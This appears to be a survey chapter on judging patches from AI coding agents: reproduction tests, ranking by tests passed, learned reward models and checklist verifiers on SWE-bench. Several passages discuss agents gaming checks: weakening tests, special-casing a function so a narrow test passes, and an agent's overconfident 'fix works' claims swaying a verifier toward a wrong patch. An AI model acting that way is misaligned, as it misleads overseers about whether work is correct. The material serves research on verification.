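A failed test may harm a verifier a little or a lot, depending on what is wrong with the test. *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench* (Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2026) examined 994 tests written by AssertFlip and OpenHands, each using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini. The benchmark's grading failed 435 of them. Two researchers independently labelled every failure, with almost perfect agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.953, where 1 is perfect agreement), and a third settled disagreements.

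They sorted the failures into three classes:

- **Mechanical failures** made up 258 of the 435, or 59%. Most were environment errors (120), which stop a test before it starts, or wrong uses of a library (101). One Django issue concerned tables named after SQL keywords, and the generated test crashed because it never created the table. Another 26 tests expected the right content in the wrong format, such as two dimension names in reverse order.
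- **Misimplementations** made up 158, or 36%. These tests follow the wrong sequence of steps (65), make the wrong assertion (58) or supply the wrong input or stand-in object (35). A test for an indexing error in Astropy, an astronomy library, accepted only an empty list although other results were also valid.
- **Misunderstood requirements** made up only 19, or 4%. One test ignored the part of a Django issue that called for the framework's migration library.

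Filippelli and colleagues report that the two larger classes together make up 30.0% of all generated tests, but their counts give 41.9%. The classes also don't cleanly separate technical slips from failures of understanding. Using a library incorrectly counts as mechanical, though it often reflects missing knowledge of the project.

The tool and the model both changed the mixture:

| | AssertFlip, GPT-4o-mini | AssertFlip, GPT-5-mini | OpenHands, GPT-4o-mini | OpenHands, GPT-5-mini |
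|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated tests | 71 | 263 | 196 | 464 |
| Mechanical failures | 10 | 20 | 127 | 101 |
| Misimplementations | 18 | 21 | 49 | 70 |
| Misunderstood requirements | 0 | 4 | 4 | 11 |
| Valid tests | 43 | 218 | 16 | 282 |

With GPT-5-mini, 17.1% of AssertFlip's tests failed, compared with 39.2% of OpenHands's. AssertFlip starts from a test that already passes on the buggy code, so a broken set-up shows up early, and AssertFlip often returns no test. Despite its higher failure rate, OpenHands produced more valid tests, 282 to 218, because it returned many more tests overall. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, AssertFlip produced more valid tests, 43 to 16. OpenHands with the stronger model better suits someone who wants a test for as many issues as possible, while AssertFlip better suits a verifier that depends on the tests being valid.

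The stronger model mostly eliminated mechanical failures. Environment errors affected 41.3% of OpenHands's tests with GPT-4o-mini and 7.3% with GPT-5-mini. The share of misunderstood requirements rose slightly, from 2.0% to 2.4%. On the Django migration issue, the weaker model's test had crashed on a missing module before it could reveal a misunderstanding. Misunderstandings may make up a larger share of failures as models improve, although the counts here are very small.

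A test that always crashes doesn't help sort patches, because it rejects every candidate. A wrong assertion can do more damage because some incorrect patch may happen to satisfy it. The 58 wrong assertions are therefore a greater concern than the same number of crashes would be, at least when other tests remain to rank the patches. If a verifier relies on a single test to accept or reject patches, a crash is just as bad, since it rejects every correct patch.

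Filippelli and colleagues also tried to prevent the failures by adding a one-sentence hint to the issue in 11 failed cases. The hints asked the model, for example, to take care with a named library or to make its assertions cover all valid file formats. Seven of the new tests were valid, including all three where the earlier test had made a wrong assertion, but only two of the six where it had misused a library. The hints were written by people who had already diagnosed the failures, so the experiment shows that the information helps, but not that a system could find it unaided.

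### What a valid test can miss

Even a valid fail-to-pass test can give the wrong verdict on a patch. Suppose an agent responds to the `median` bug with this:

```python
def median(values):
    ordered = sorted(values)
    if len(ordered) == 4:
        return (ordered[1] + ordered[2]) / 2
    return ordered[(len(ordered) - 1) // 2]
```

The issue mentioned only the list `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, for which the patched function now returns 2.5, so a valid test that checks only this list will pass. But the function still returns 3 for `[1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6]`, where the median is 3.5. The existing tests won't catch this error either if they contain only lists of odd length.

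Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, cite work by Guo and colleagues from the same year on how a valid test that covers only one manifestation of an issue can steer an agent towards a partial patch. An agent that sees the test may stop as soon as its patch passes, in which case the test has helped cause the incomplete fix as well as failing to detect it.

A valid test can also be too strict. One of Ahmed and Shinnar's examples comes from jackson-core, a Java library for reading JSON. A user complained that `getTextBuffer` returned `null` for empty text at first, but an empty array after a call to another method. The developers' test checks that the array has length zero both times. The generated test requires both calls to return the same array object. The developers' fix happens to satisfy this, so the test counts as valid. A patch that created a new empty array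 on each call would pass the developers' test and fail the generated one, even though the user asked only for consistent behaviour.

The fail-to-pass rate can't show either problem, because it is based on results from just two versions of the code. Measuring how a test performs on other patches requires a collection of correct and incorrect ones.

Tests that an agent writes or chooses while working are often even weaker. Xu and Wu recorded the checks that agents using GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, ran after they began editing. They replayed each check on the original code, the agent's version at that moment and the developers' fix. Of the 2,548 passing checks that they could compare, 46.0% gave no information about the bug, in most cases presumably because they would also have passed on the original code. In 23.8% of ordinary runs, the agent submitted a patch without any passing check that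 distinguished the fixed behaviour from the bug.

The 46.0% is not an error rate for reproduction tests, because these checks include existing tests that an agent reran to see whether it had broken anything. Rerunning those tests is sensible, but it is a problem when an agent has no other evidence and treats a pass as confirmation of the fix.

Xu and Wu then told some agents when a check that passed on the patched code also passed on the original code. Compared with a general reminder to reconsider the evidence, this lowered the share of runs that ended without an informative check by 7.8 percentage points. Agents had better grounds for trusting their patches, but the share of issues resolved did not detectably change.

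### Ranking patches by the number of tests they pass

With several tests, a verifier can rank patches by how many each one passes. *R2E-Gym* combines this count with the repository's existing tests. Each candidate patch *k* gets the score

score(*k*) = the number of generated tests that patch *k* passes, if no other candidate has a better regression result; otherwise 0.

The generated tests therefore count only for patches that match the best regression result among the candidates, even if that result includes some failures. This is useful when a correct fix has to change some old behaviour, because the correct patches will all fail the same outdated test and can stay tied. But a patch that changes nothing passes that test and gets the best regression result, so the rule eliminates every correct patch unless the verifier has left the test out.

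Suppose there are three patches for the `median` bug. Patch A averages the middle two values of any even-length list and is correct. Patch B is the one above, which handles only lists of length four. Patch C averages two neighbouring values for every list, so it breaks lists of odd length. The repository has two existing tests, and a model writes ten more:

| Tests | Patch A | Patch B | Patch C |
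|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tests passed, out of 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Six generated tests with four-element lists | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Two generated tests with odd-length lists | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| One generated test with a bad import | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One generated test that expects `None` for an empty list | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Generated tests passed, out of 10 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Score | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The existing tests eliminate Patch C. Patches A and B tie at eight, and a random choice between them would be wrong half the time. Eight of the ten tests are correct and run properly, but none of them uses an even-length list of any size other than four. Adding `median([1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6]) == 3.5` would break the tie in favour of A, while more four-element lists would only raise both scores.

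A single toxic test could also break the tie in favor of the wrong patch. If the model replaced the empty-list test with `median([1, 2]) == 1`, Patch A would correctly return 1.5 and fail, while Patch B would pass because it still returns the lower of two values. B would then win nine to eight.

*R2E-Gym* found that usually fewer than 20% of generated tests distinguish top-ranked correct patches from top-ranked incorrect ones, so a set of ten usually has at most one useful test. It measured this on a subset of SWE-bench Verified, using tests from its own trained agent, a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Agentless. Many tests passed on the buggy code, so they didn't reproduce the bug. Many others failed even on the reference patch, mainly because of errors in the tests themselves.

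Toxic tests were rare overall and their share never exceeded 10%, but even that share matters when useful tests are just as rare. If only one test in ten separates two patches, one toxic test is enough to cancel it out.

These limits show up in patch selection. *R2E-Gym* generated 26 patches for each issue in SWE-bench Verified with its own 32-billion-parameter agent. At least one patch was correct for 64.4% of issues, while a single attempt by the same agent succeeded on 34.4%. When existing and generated tests were used to select one patch per issue, the success rate levelled off at 43.7% (Best@26). This selection gained about 9 of the 30 percentage points that perfect selection would have added to a single attempt. Generating more candidates made it more likely that at least one was correct, but it also added incorrect patches that the tests could fail to distinguish from correct ones.

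The testing agent in this experiment used a 2024 model, and nobody appears to have repeated the measurement with the systems that now exceed 80% on SWT-Bench Verified. Better generators should produce fewer broken tests, but not necessarily more tests that distinguish correct patches from incorrect ones, because most are built to write one valid test and covering additional cases doesn't raise their benchmark score.

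### Filtering patches and looking for agreement

A simpler use of a generated test is to keep only the patches that make the test go from failing to passing. In 2024 Mündler and colleagues found that filtering SWE-agent's patches with generated tests doubled its precision, the share of accepted patches that were correct.

Filtering can only lower recall, the share of correct patches that are kept. The loss must have been considerable with the tests of that time, because SWE-agent wrote a valid test for fewer than one issue in five. When a test crashes or already passes on the buggy code, the filter discards even a correct patch. The loss would be smaller if the issues that SWE-agent could test were mostly the ones it could also fix. Losing correct patches is acceptable for a user who wants to review only a few promising ones, but not for one who needs an answer for every issue.

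Newer tests have also modestly improved a complete repair system. Zhang and colleagues gave ReProAgent's tests to Agentless, which generates several patches and filters them. With Qwen3-Coder, resolved issues rose from 188 to 201 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified and from 93 to 100 of the 300 in SWE-bench Lite. ReProAgent can write a valid test for about 60% of issues with this model, but filtering with its tests resolved only another 2.6% of the issues in Verified. Better filtering can help only when Agentless has generated a correct patch that it would not otherwise have chosen, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how often that happened.

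Using the tests as feedback brought a larger gain. In a simple repair loop, the model tried again whenever its patch failed the generated test, for up to five rounds. Resolved issues rose from 194 to 226 on Verified and from 99 to 120 on Lite. Part of the gain may come from the extra attempts, because the comparison system made only one.

Another approach is to look for agreement between tests and patches, so that no single test has to be reliable. CodeT, a 2022 method by Bei Chen and colleagues, applied this to programming problems before the current repository benchmarks existed. It samples many solutions and many tests, then groups solutions that pass the same tests. A group ranks higher if it contains more solutions and passes more tests. Filippelli and colleagues compare the method to RANSAC, a procedure for fitting a model to data with many outliers.

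In the `median` example, six patches that behave like A and pass eight tests would outrank a single copy of B that passes nine, so the toxic test would no longer determine the result. As with LIBRO's vote among tests, agreement among patches is misleading when most of them share a mistake, such as handling only four-element lists.

DPIAgent instead uses candidate patches to choose among tests. A version that selected tests using only the number of patches each one passed on came within 0.4 points of the full procedure. Ranking tests by code coverage alone was only two or three points better than choosing at random.

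This experiment measures the quality of the chosen tests, not whether they then select better patches. It shows that agreement helps identify valid tests even when some of the patches are wrong. With Opus 4.5, at least one of the six tests was valid for 89.2% of issues, but selection raised the rate of valid tests only from 79.0% to 81.4%, about a quarter of the possible improvement.

Ahmed and Shinnar found a similar gap in Java, where a language model chose among six tests by reading their output on the old code, without any candidate patches. With either Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.2, at least one of the six tests was valid for 54.8% of issues. When only some of the tests were valid, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose a valid one 64.1% of the time and GPT-5.2 did so 73.8% of the time.

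## Reward models that score a patch without running it

When patches are scored by how many of ten generated tests they pass, only eleven scores are possible, so correct and incorrect patches often tie. A reward model, which some papers call a critic, is an execution-free verifier that scores each attempt on a continuous scale, typically from 0 to 1. It usually takes the whole trajectory as input.

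### From test results to a score

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, described the construction that most later work follows:

1. Collect issues that already have tests. SWE-Gym, their dataset, contains 2,438 issues from 11 Python repositories, each with an environment in which the tests run.
2. Have agents attempt the issues. The attempts came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a copy of the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that Pan and colleagues had fine-tuned themselves.
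3. Run the developer tests on each final patch and label the trajectory successful or unsuccessful. They kept 1,318 of each.
4. Fine-tune a language model to read a trajectory and answer YES or NO.

The score comes from the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers:

score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

Software for running language models usually returns these probabilities as natural logarithms. Suppose the log-probability is −0.357 for YES and −1.609 for NO. Taking exponentials gives probabilities of 0.70 and 0.20, and the remaining 0.10 belongs to other possible words. The score is 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.20), or 0.78. If another attempt at the same issue gets −0.223 and −2.303, its probabilities are 0.80 and 0.10 and its score is 0.89. The model's answer is YES for both attempts, but the second ranks higher.

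The finished model needs no tests from the repository it judges, but its training labels came from other repositories' tests. Setting up SWE-Gym's 11 repositories took about 200 hours of human work and 10,000 hours of processor time. A developer can use the resulting verifier on a repository with no tests without repeating that work.

Errors in the tests also become errors in the labels. If a test suite misses a bug, the model learns to answer YES to an incorrect patch. When Shum and colleagues built SWE-RM, they removed issues that no agent had solved, because such issues often have unfair tests or vague descriptions. This presumably also removed some issues that were simply hard. They mention only fail-to-pass tests as the source of their labels. If they did not also use regression tests, a patch that fixed the bug but broke something else would have counted as a success.

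### The first verifiers

Pan and colleagues' agent resolved 20.6% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per issue. It resolved 32.0% when the verifier chose among 16 attempts, and would have resolved 42.8% with perfect selection. The verifier therefore achieved about half of the possible improvement.

The verifier's training set was probably too small. Training with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights, gave a Best@8 of 29.8%, while updating the whole model gave 27.2%. Pan and colleagues suggest that LoRA may have acted as regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its training examples. Model size also mattered in a separate experiment on SWE-bench Lite, where results with a 7-billion-parameter verifier stopped improving after four attempts per issue, while results with a 32-billion-parameter verifier were still improving at eight.

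*R2E-Gym* used the same formula with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, and 5,700 trajectories, half of them successful. Its verifier reached a Best@26 of 42.8%, almost as high as the 43.7% reached with the existing and generated tests on the same 26 attempts per issue.

The OpenHands critic predicts a number for every step of an attempt. Wang (2025), in *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model*, added an output layer for this purpose to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The training target for the last step is 1 if the patch passes the tests and 0 if it fails. The target for each earlier step *t* is slightly lower than the next one:

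r(*t*) = 0.99 × r(*t* + 1)

The target fifty steps before the end of a successful attempt is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. Every target in a failed attempt is 0. Wang argues that this helps the model learn which actions contributed to the outcome. However, each target depends only on the outcome and the number of steps left, so a mistake the agent later undid gets the same target as a useful step at the same point. The model can learn the difference only by comparing many trajectories.

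The critic raised the share of resolved issues from 60.6% to 66.4% when given five attempts per issue by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Wang found it more effective than prompting an existing model to rank the attempts.

### More data, different ratios and longer inputs

All three of these verifiers were trained on data from about ten repositories and accepted at most 32,000 tokens (words or word fragments). For SWE-RM, Shum and colleagues collected over 400,000 trajectories, of which about 100,000 were usable. The usable ones came from some 170 repositories. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion at a time. To test each version, they made 32 attempts at every issue in SWE-bench Verified with two policies, Qwen3-Coder-Flash and the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max.

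Reward models trained on fewer than 5,000 examples could get worse at selecting patches as the number of candidates grew, while those trained on more than 20,000 generally got better. Increasing the training set from 25,000 to 100,000 examples improved selection little, but calibration continued to benefit from more data after selection had leveled off. A model trained on 500 examples had a calibration error of 0.481, seven times that of the model trained on 100,000.

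More candidates can make selection worse because a single overrated patch is enough to make the verifier choose wrongly. Suppose a verifier scores 2% of incorrect patches above every correct one and makes no other errors. If half of the candidates are incorrect, the chance that an overrated patch wins is 4% with four candidates (1 − 0.98²) and 28% with 32 (1 − 0.98¹⁶).

A small training set doesn't always have this effect. Pan and colleagues' verifier was trained on only 2,636 examples, and its results were still improving at 16 candidates, perhaps because about two thirds of the examples came from the agent it judged.

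Shum and colleagues also varied the ratio of successful to unsuccessful trajectories while keeping the total fixed:

| Successful : unsuccessful | Flash, Best@32 | Flash, calibration error | Max, Best@32 | Max, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 62.0% | 0.080 | 71.0% | 0.121 |
| 1:1 | 60.8% | 0.132 | 70.2% | 0.157 |
| 1:2 | 61.0% | 0.235 | 69.4% | 0.371 |
| 1:4 | 61.6% | 0.185 | 71.8% | 0.299 |
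| 1:8 | 60.2% | 0.349 | 70.6% | 0.541 |

They chose a 2:1 ratio, which has the best calibration and AUC for both policies. The ratio hardly affects selection. The best and worst ratios differ by at most 2.4 points, or 12 issues, and 1:4 gave the best result for Max.

The ratio of successful to failed training examples probably affects calibration by changing how often the verifier predicts success. At 1:8, only 11% of the examples are successful, so the verifier learns to predict failure, but Qwen3-Coder-Max succeeds in 67% of its attempts. This 56-point difference is close to the measured calibration error of 0.541. At 2:1, 67% of the examples are successful, which matches Max's success rate. This can't be the whole explanation, because Flash succeeds in only 51.6% of its attempts, yet the verifier's calibration error on Flash was lower at 2:1 than at 1:1. Even so, a verifier that is well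 calibrated for one agent may not be for a much weaker or stronger one.

Adding more sources of training data made little difference to selection. A verifier trained only on SWE-rebench, a large collection of GitHub issues, reached 61.2% with Flash and 71.8% with Max. Adding trajectories from two other datasets left both figures unchanged.

The length of input that the verifier could read had a larger effect:

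| Maximum input (tokens) | Trajectories short enough to score | Best@32 |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.5% | 66.8% |
| 32,000 | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| 64,000 | 88.3% | 70.6% |
| 128,000 | 99.5% | 73.0% |
| 256,000 | 100% | 74.4% |

These figures appear to be for Qwen3-Coder-Max, which resolves 67.0% with a single attempt. At 16,000 tokens the verifier could score almost no attempts, so its 66.8% is about what a random choice would give. The improvement from 66.8% to 74.4% therefore comes mostly from being able to score more attempts, not from reading each one more thoroughly. Long attempts also tend to belong to hard issues, where a correct patch is most worth finding. The last step in the table made only about 80 more of the 16,000 trajectories scorable but added 1.4 points, or seven issues, so chance may have contributed.

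Reading long inputs takes fairly few computing resources because the model outputs only one token. Shum and colleagues estimate that a verifier that reads 256,000 tokens needs about twice the GPU memory of one that reads 32,000, and fits on two A100 cards.

### How SWE-RM compares with earlier verifiers

Shum and colleagues ran the finished model and several earlier verifiers on the same attempts. DeepSWE, a 2025 system, has a test-based verifier and a learned one, both developed from those in R2E-Gym.

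| Verifier | Flash, Best@32 | Flash, AUC | Max, Best@32 | Max, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (single attempt) | 51.6% | – | 67.0% | – |
| Agentless, generated tests | 52.6% | – | 65.0% | – |
| DeepSWE, generated tests | 54.6% | – | 67.6% | – |
| SWE-Gym, learned | 51.2% | 0.776 | 65.4% | 0.752 |
| DeepSWE, learned | 53.2% | 0.758 | 66.2% | 0.740 |
| SWE-RM, learned | 62.0% | 0.783 | 74.6% | 0.768 |

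SWE-RM raised the score over that of a single attempt by 10.4 points with Flash and 7.6 with Max. No other verifier in the comparison gained more than 3 points with Flash or 1 point with Max, and several did worse than no selection.

On Flash's attempts, SWE-Gym's verifier and SWE-RM had nearly the same AUC (0.776 and 0.783), but their selections differed by almost 11 points. Each AUC pools attempts at all 500 issues, so a verifier can raise it partly by recognising which issues are easy.

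SWE-RM's lead comes partly from its longer input. SWE-Gym's verifier accepts at most 32,000 tokens, and SWE-RM reached only 67.4% with the same limit, slightly below the score of DeepSWE's tests. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the larger training set contributed.

Current agents are also stronger than those in this experiment. Jiang and colleagues cite 80.3% for agents using Claude Fable 5 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. SWE-RM added less to the stronger of its two policies, and a verifier has fewer bad patches to catch when the agent rarely fails.

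### Learning from real use

Reward models can also learn from labels other than test results. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a critic mainly on records of people working with the OpenHands agent. They divided about 38,000 conversations into 152,000 segments, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent declared the work finished.

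They tried two measures of success:

- **Merging** means that developers accepted the pull request containing the segment's code. Every segment linked to a merged request counts as a success, even if later work replaced its code.
- **Code survival** is the share of the lines a segment added or changed that remain in the merged version. If an agent writes 40 lines and a developer deletes 10 before merging, survival is 0.75. The best version of the critic counted only a survival of 1 as success.

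Neither merging nor survival establishes that the code is correct. A reviewer can merge a patch with a hidden bug, or rewrite a correct one for style. Both measures were also rarely available, with merge results for 6% of segments and survival for 4%.

To use the other segments, Wang and colleagues defined 24 features, which they call rubrics. Most describe the agent's behaviour, such as misunderstanding the request, skipping tests or repeating a failed action. Others describe the user's reply, such as a correction or a request to undo the change. The OpenAI model o3 labelled every segment without access to its outcome. They then trained a much smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, to predict the rubrics and, where available, the outcome. This model takes about one second per segment, compared with 17 for o3. Its training data also included 4,238 SWE-Gym trajectories, so some of its labels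 came from tests.

Wang and colleagues tested it on SWE-bench Verified with eight attempts per issue, four by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four by Claude Opus 4.5. On 148 issues some attempts succeeded and others failed, so only there could selection make a difference. The last two columns show the gain or loss, in percentage points, when the critic chose among four attempts by a single model:

| Training | Best@8, both models | Sonnet only | Opus only |
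|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 57.9% | – | – |
| SWE-Gym trajectories only | 45.6% | +3.9 | −8.8 |
| Code survival, no rubrics | 63.6% | +7.0 | −8.1 |
| Code survival and rubrics | 73.8% | +3.9 | +2.6 |

The gain of 15.9 points corresponds to about 24 of the 148 issues, or 4.7 points on the full benchmark.

Most of that gain seems to come from choosing between the two models. With four attempts from both models, the critic beat a random choice by 14.8 points, but with four attempts from one model the gain was at most 3.9. A critic can do well on the mixed pool by recognising which model's attempts tend to succeed. Someone who runs a single agent several times can expect a gain closer to the single-model result.

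The critic trained only on SWE-Gym trajectories did worse than chance. This is weak evidence against test-based labels, because SWE-RM was also trained on such labels and selected well. The failed critic was a much smaller model than SWE-RM and was trained on 4,238 examples, within the range where Shum and colleagues saw selection deteriorate. On real conversations it also did no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.48 for merging and 0.45 for survival, while the critic trained on survival and rubrics reached 0.69 for survival. Passing tests may well differ from surviving review, but the failed critic was also trained only on single-request benchmark attempts, which are unlike long conversations.

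An agent can also use the score to decide when to stop trying. Wang and colleagues accepted the first attempt that scored above 0.5, with a limit of eight attempts. OpenHands (2026) reports that this took 1.35 attempts on average and beat a random choice by 17.7 points, slightly more than picking the highest-scoring of all eight did. The difference is small, but it is consistent with the problem of overrated patches, since scoring fewer candidates makes the verifier less likely to encounter one.

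### What the score depends on

Most of these models take the agent's steps as input along with the patch, although only the patch determines whether the issue is fixed. *R2E-Gym* measured the effect of including these steps by training verifiers on different inputs. The agent's "thoughts" are the reasoning and comments it writes between commands.

| Input | Trajectories classified correctly | Best@26 |
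|---|---|---|
| Trajectory and patch | 71.8% | 42.8% |
| Same, without the agent's thoughts | 68.8% | 41.4% |
| Patch only | 68.0% | 37.6% |

A single attempt succeeded on 34.4% of issues. Selecting among attempts with a verifier that read only the patch raised this by 3.2 points, and adding the trajectory raised it by another 5.2. *R2E-Gym* concludes that the verifier relies heavily on the agent's thoughts. The selection results only partly support this, because removing the thoughts lowered the success rate by only 1.4 points, or seven issues. Most of the trajectory's contribution to selection apparently came from the commands and their output.

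Classification accuracy shows a different pattern, falling by 3.0 points without the thoughts and by only another 0.8 without the rest of the trajectory as well. This may be because an agent's comments reveal whether it found the issue easy, which would help in judging attempts at different issues but not in choosing among attempts at the same one.

*R2E-Gym* also examined attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input, for one incorrect patch that the verifier had accepted. The patch was for a SymPy function that checks mappings between mathematical groups. The passages with the most attention included the agent's closing list of achievements, where it claimed to have handled edge cases, and a comment beginning "Great! The fix works." They also included script output that reported success for two groups.

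That output was real, but it came from the agent's own script, and the patch still failed the developers' tests. The same thing could happen with `median` if an agent special-cases lists of length four. It can run the example in the issue, get 2.5 and truthfully report the result. A verifier that gave this output too much weight would accept the patch, even though the mistake is visible in the condition `len(ordered) == 4`. However, attention weights may not show what caused a model's answer, and a single trajectory can't show how often this happens.

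*R2E-Gym* treats the verifier's reliance on the agent's thoughts as a bias, because the verifier can judge a patch by the agent's tone instead of the patch's technical merits. There is a good case for treating the rest of the trajectory as legitimate evidence, since a verifier that runs nothing can learn how the code behaves from tests the agent ran. The agent's conduct is also informative. In Wang and colleagues' data, attempts with incomplete changes or too little testing, debugging or analysis succeeded 15 to 21 percentage points less often on benchmarks. A human reviewer would also trust a patch less if its author had never run it.

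An agent's claim that its fix works is weaker evidence, because the agent can make the claim whether or not it is true. The claim is useful only if confident agents are right more often than hesitant ones, and that relationship can vary between models. Wang and colleagues' critic without rubrics may have relied on such a pattern, since it improved results on Sonnet's attempts but worsened them on Opus's. Adding rubrics led to gains with both models, perhaps by directing the critic towards behaviour that matters for any model.

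A more direct test would keep the patch and command output fixed, rewrite the agent's comments, and see whether the score changed. If it did, the verifier would be responding to the claims themselves.

The answer matters most for code that can't be run. An agent can't produce test output there, so its trajectory contains only the files it read, the changes it made and its own assessment of them. SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and most other sources of training trajectories consist of issues that come with working environments, so these verifiers have been trained on few attempts without test output.

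## Verifiers that inspect the repository or predict test results

A patch shows only the lines that the agent changed, and a trajectory shows only the files that it opened. Neither necessarily shows whether the program runs the changed code. Suppose the statistics library also has a `summary` function in `report.py`, and a user reports that `summary([1, 2, 3, 4])` gives a median of 2. An agent finds `median` in `stats.py` and makes it average the two middle values. The new code is correct, but `summary` uses its own helper function, `_middle`, instead of `median`, so the user still sees 2. If the agent never ran the example or opened `report.py`, a verifier that reads only the patch and the trajectory has no evidence against the fix.

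Zeng and colleagues describe this as a weakness of earlier execution-free verifiers. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning*, report a similar problem with general-purpose models, which often misjudged patches because they couldn't see the code the patches depended on.

Four designs supply the missing evidence in different ways. In Agentic Rubrics (January 2026), an agent explores the repository and writes a checklist for grading patches. R4P (October 2025), the system by Xu and colleagues, compares several patches for the same issue. SWE-World's reward model (February 2026) predicts the report that the tests would have produced. Dockerless (June 2026) sends agents to search the repository for answers to specific questions. The designs need different inputs:

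| Verifier | Searches the repository | Compares several patches | Needs the developers' tests | Needs the reference patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Rubrics | yes | no | no | no |
| R4P | no | yes | no | no |
| SWE-World's reward model | no | no | yes | yes |
| Dockerless | yes | no | no | yes |

Only Agentic Rubrics and R4P can judge a fix for an issue that nobody has solved yet.

### Agentic Rubrics: a checklist written from the code

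The method of Raghavendra and colleagues has two stages. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 receives the issue and the repository as it was before the fix. It can search files and run commands for up to 30 turns before submitting a checklist. Each item is a short statement about what a good patch should do, with a weight of 1 (nice to have), 2 (important) or 3 (essential). The items fall under four headings: which files and functions the patch changes, whether it meets the requirements in the issue, whether it avoids cheating (such as weakening a test), and how the changed code should behave when it runs.

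In the second stage, GPT-5 reads the issue, the checklist and one candidate patch, and marks each item 1 or 0. The patch's score is the weighted share of items it satisfies:

score = Σ(weight × mark) / Σ(weight)

Claude's real checklists average more than 20 items. A short one for the `summary` issue might look like this:

| Item | Weight | Patch to `median` only | Patch that makes `summary` call a corrected `median` |
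|---|---|---|---|
| Changes `_middle` in `report.py` | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| `summary([1, 2, 3, 4])` gives a median of 2.5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Results for lists of odd length stay the same | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Does not weaken existing tests | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| `summary` takes the same arguments as before | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score | | 5/11 = 0.45 | 8/11 = 0.73 |

The checklist correctly ranks the working fix first, but it deducts three points from that fix for leaving `_middle` unchanged, even though changing that function was not part of the issue.

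Raghavendra and colleagues compared the method with several others on SWE-bench Verified. Two models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, each wrote 16 patches per issue, and each verifier selected one:

| Selection method | Qwen3-32B, Best@16 | Qwen3-Coder, Best@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Patch most similar to the other candidates | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
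| Similarity to a fix written by an agent | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5 judging each patch directly | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Agentic Rubrics | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect selection | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The checklist beat direct judgement by 3.5 and 4.0 points. These leads are modest given that each result has a standard error of about 2.2 points, but the comparison is more reliable than that error suggests because the verifiers chose from the same patches. No method read the agent's trajectory, so confident comments there could not have influenced the choice.

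To measure what exploring the repository adds, Raghavendra and colleagues had Claude write checklists from the issue alone. Best@16 fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B, which erased its lead over direct judgement, and by 1.4 points for Qwen3-Coder, which kept most of its lead. The gain therefore seems to come from the repository's contents for Qwen3-32B and mostly from having separate criteria for Qwen3-Coder. It isn't clear why the two models differ. Exploration also made the checklist items more specific. Without the repository, Claude wrote an item requiring a patch that "targets code paths handling relational operators". After searching the repository, it named the class and the method that the patch should add.

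The method also depends on a strong model writing the checklist. When Qwen3-32B wrote it, Best@16 on Qwen3-Coder's patches was only about 43%, well below what GPT-5 achieved with no checklist. The choice of grader mattered less, with results ranging from 52.6% for GPT-5-mini to 55.0% for GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting. A checklist written by Claude costs about $0.25 and grading a patch costs $0.003, so judging 16 patches costs $0.29 per issue, compared with $0.52 for agent-written tests.

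### When a checklist and the tests disagree

The checklist scores agree fairly well with the developer tests. On Qwen3-32B's patches, their AUC was 0.886. The area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how many of the highest-scoring patches are correct, was 0.722. Random scores would get about 0.23 on this measure because only 22.6% of the patches pass. Passing patches mostly scored between 0.85 and 1, while failing ones often scored around 0.4 to 0.5. As with SWE-RM, the AUC appears to pool patches from all 500 issues, which may inflate it.

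The developers' own fixes all pass the tests but averaged only 0.82 on Claude's checklists. Many of the lost points came from items about which files and functions to change, as with `_middle` in the example.

Raghavendra and colleagues tested whether such objections were reasonable by having GPT-5 review the checklist verdicts for 100 issues, with access to the developers' tests and fixes. For patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7, GPT-5 considered 54% of the failed items useful. Most of these pointed to a missed root cause or an unhandled edge case. It judged the other 46% faulty, for example because they required one particular implementation or repeated another item. Since GPT-5 had also graded the patches, human reviewers need to confirm the 54% figure.

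One useful objection concerned matplotlib, a Python plotting library. Saving a figure that contained a small inset plot could crash when the user asked for tight margins. Qwen3-32B's patch prevented the crash by returning a box of size zero instead of the inset's real position. The patch passed the developers' tests, but matplotlib would then ignore the inset when laying out the figure. The checklist had an item about preserving the inset's size and position, which the tests apparently did not check. Another item required the fix to set a particular attribute in a particular method, which could penalise a correct patch that worked another way.

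The agent wrote its checklists in SWE-bench's prepared environments, where it had a command line and could have run the repository's code while exploring. Grading doesn't involve running code, but the experiment doesn't show how good the checklists would be for a repository with no working environment.

### R4P: judging patches as a group

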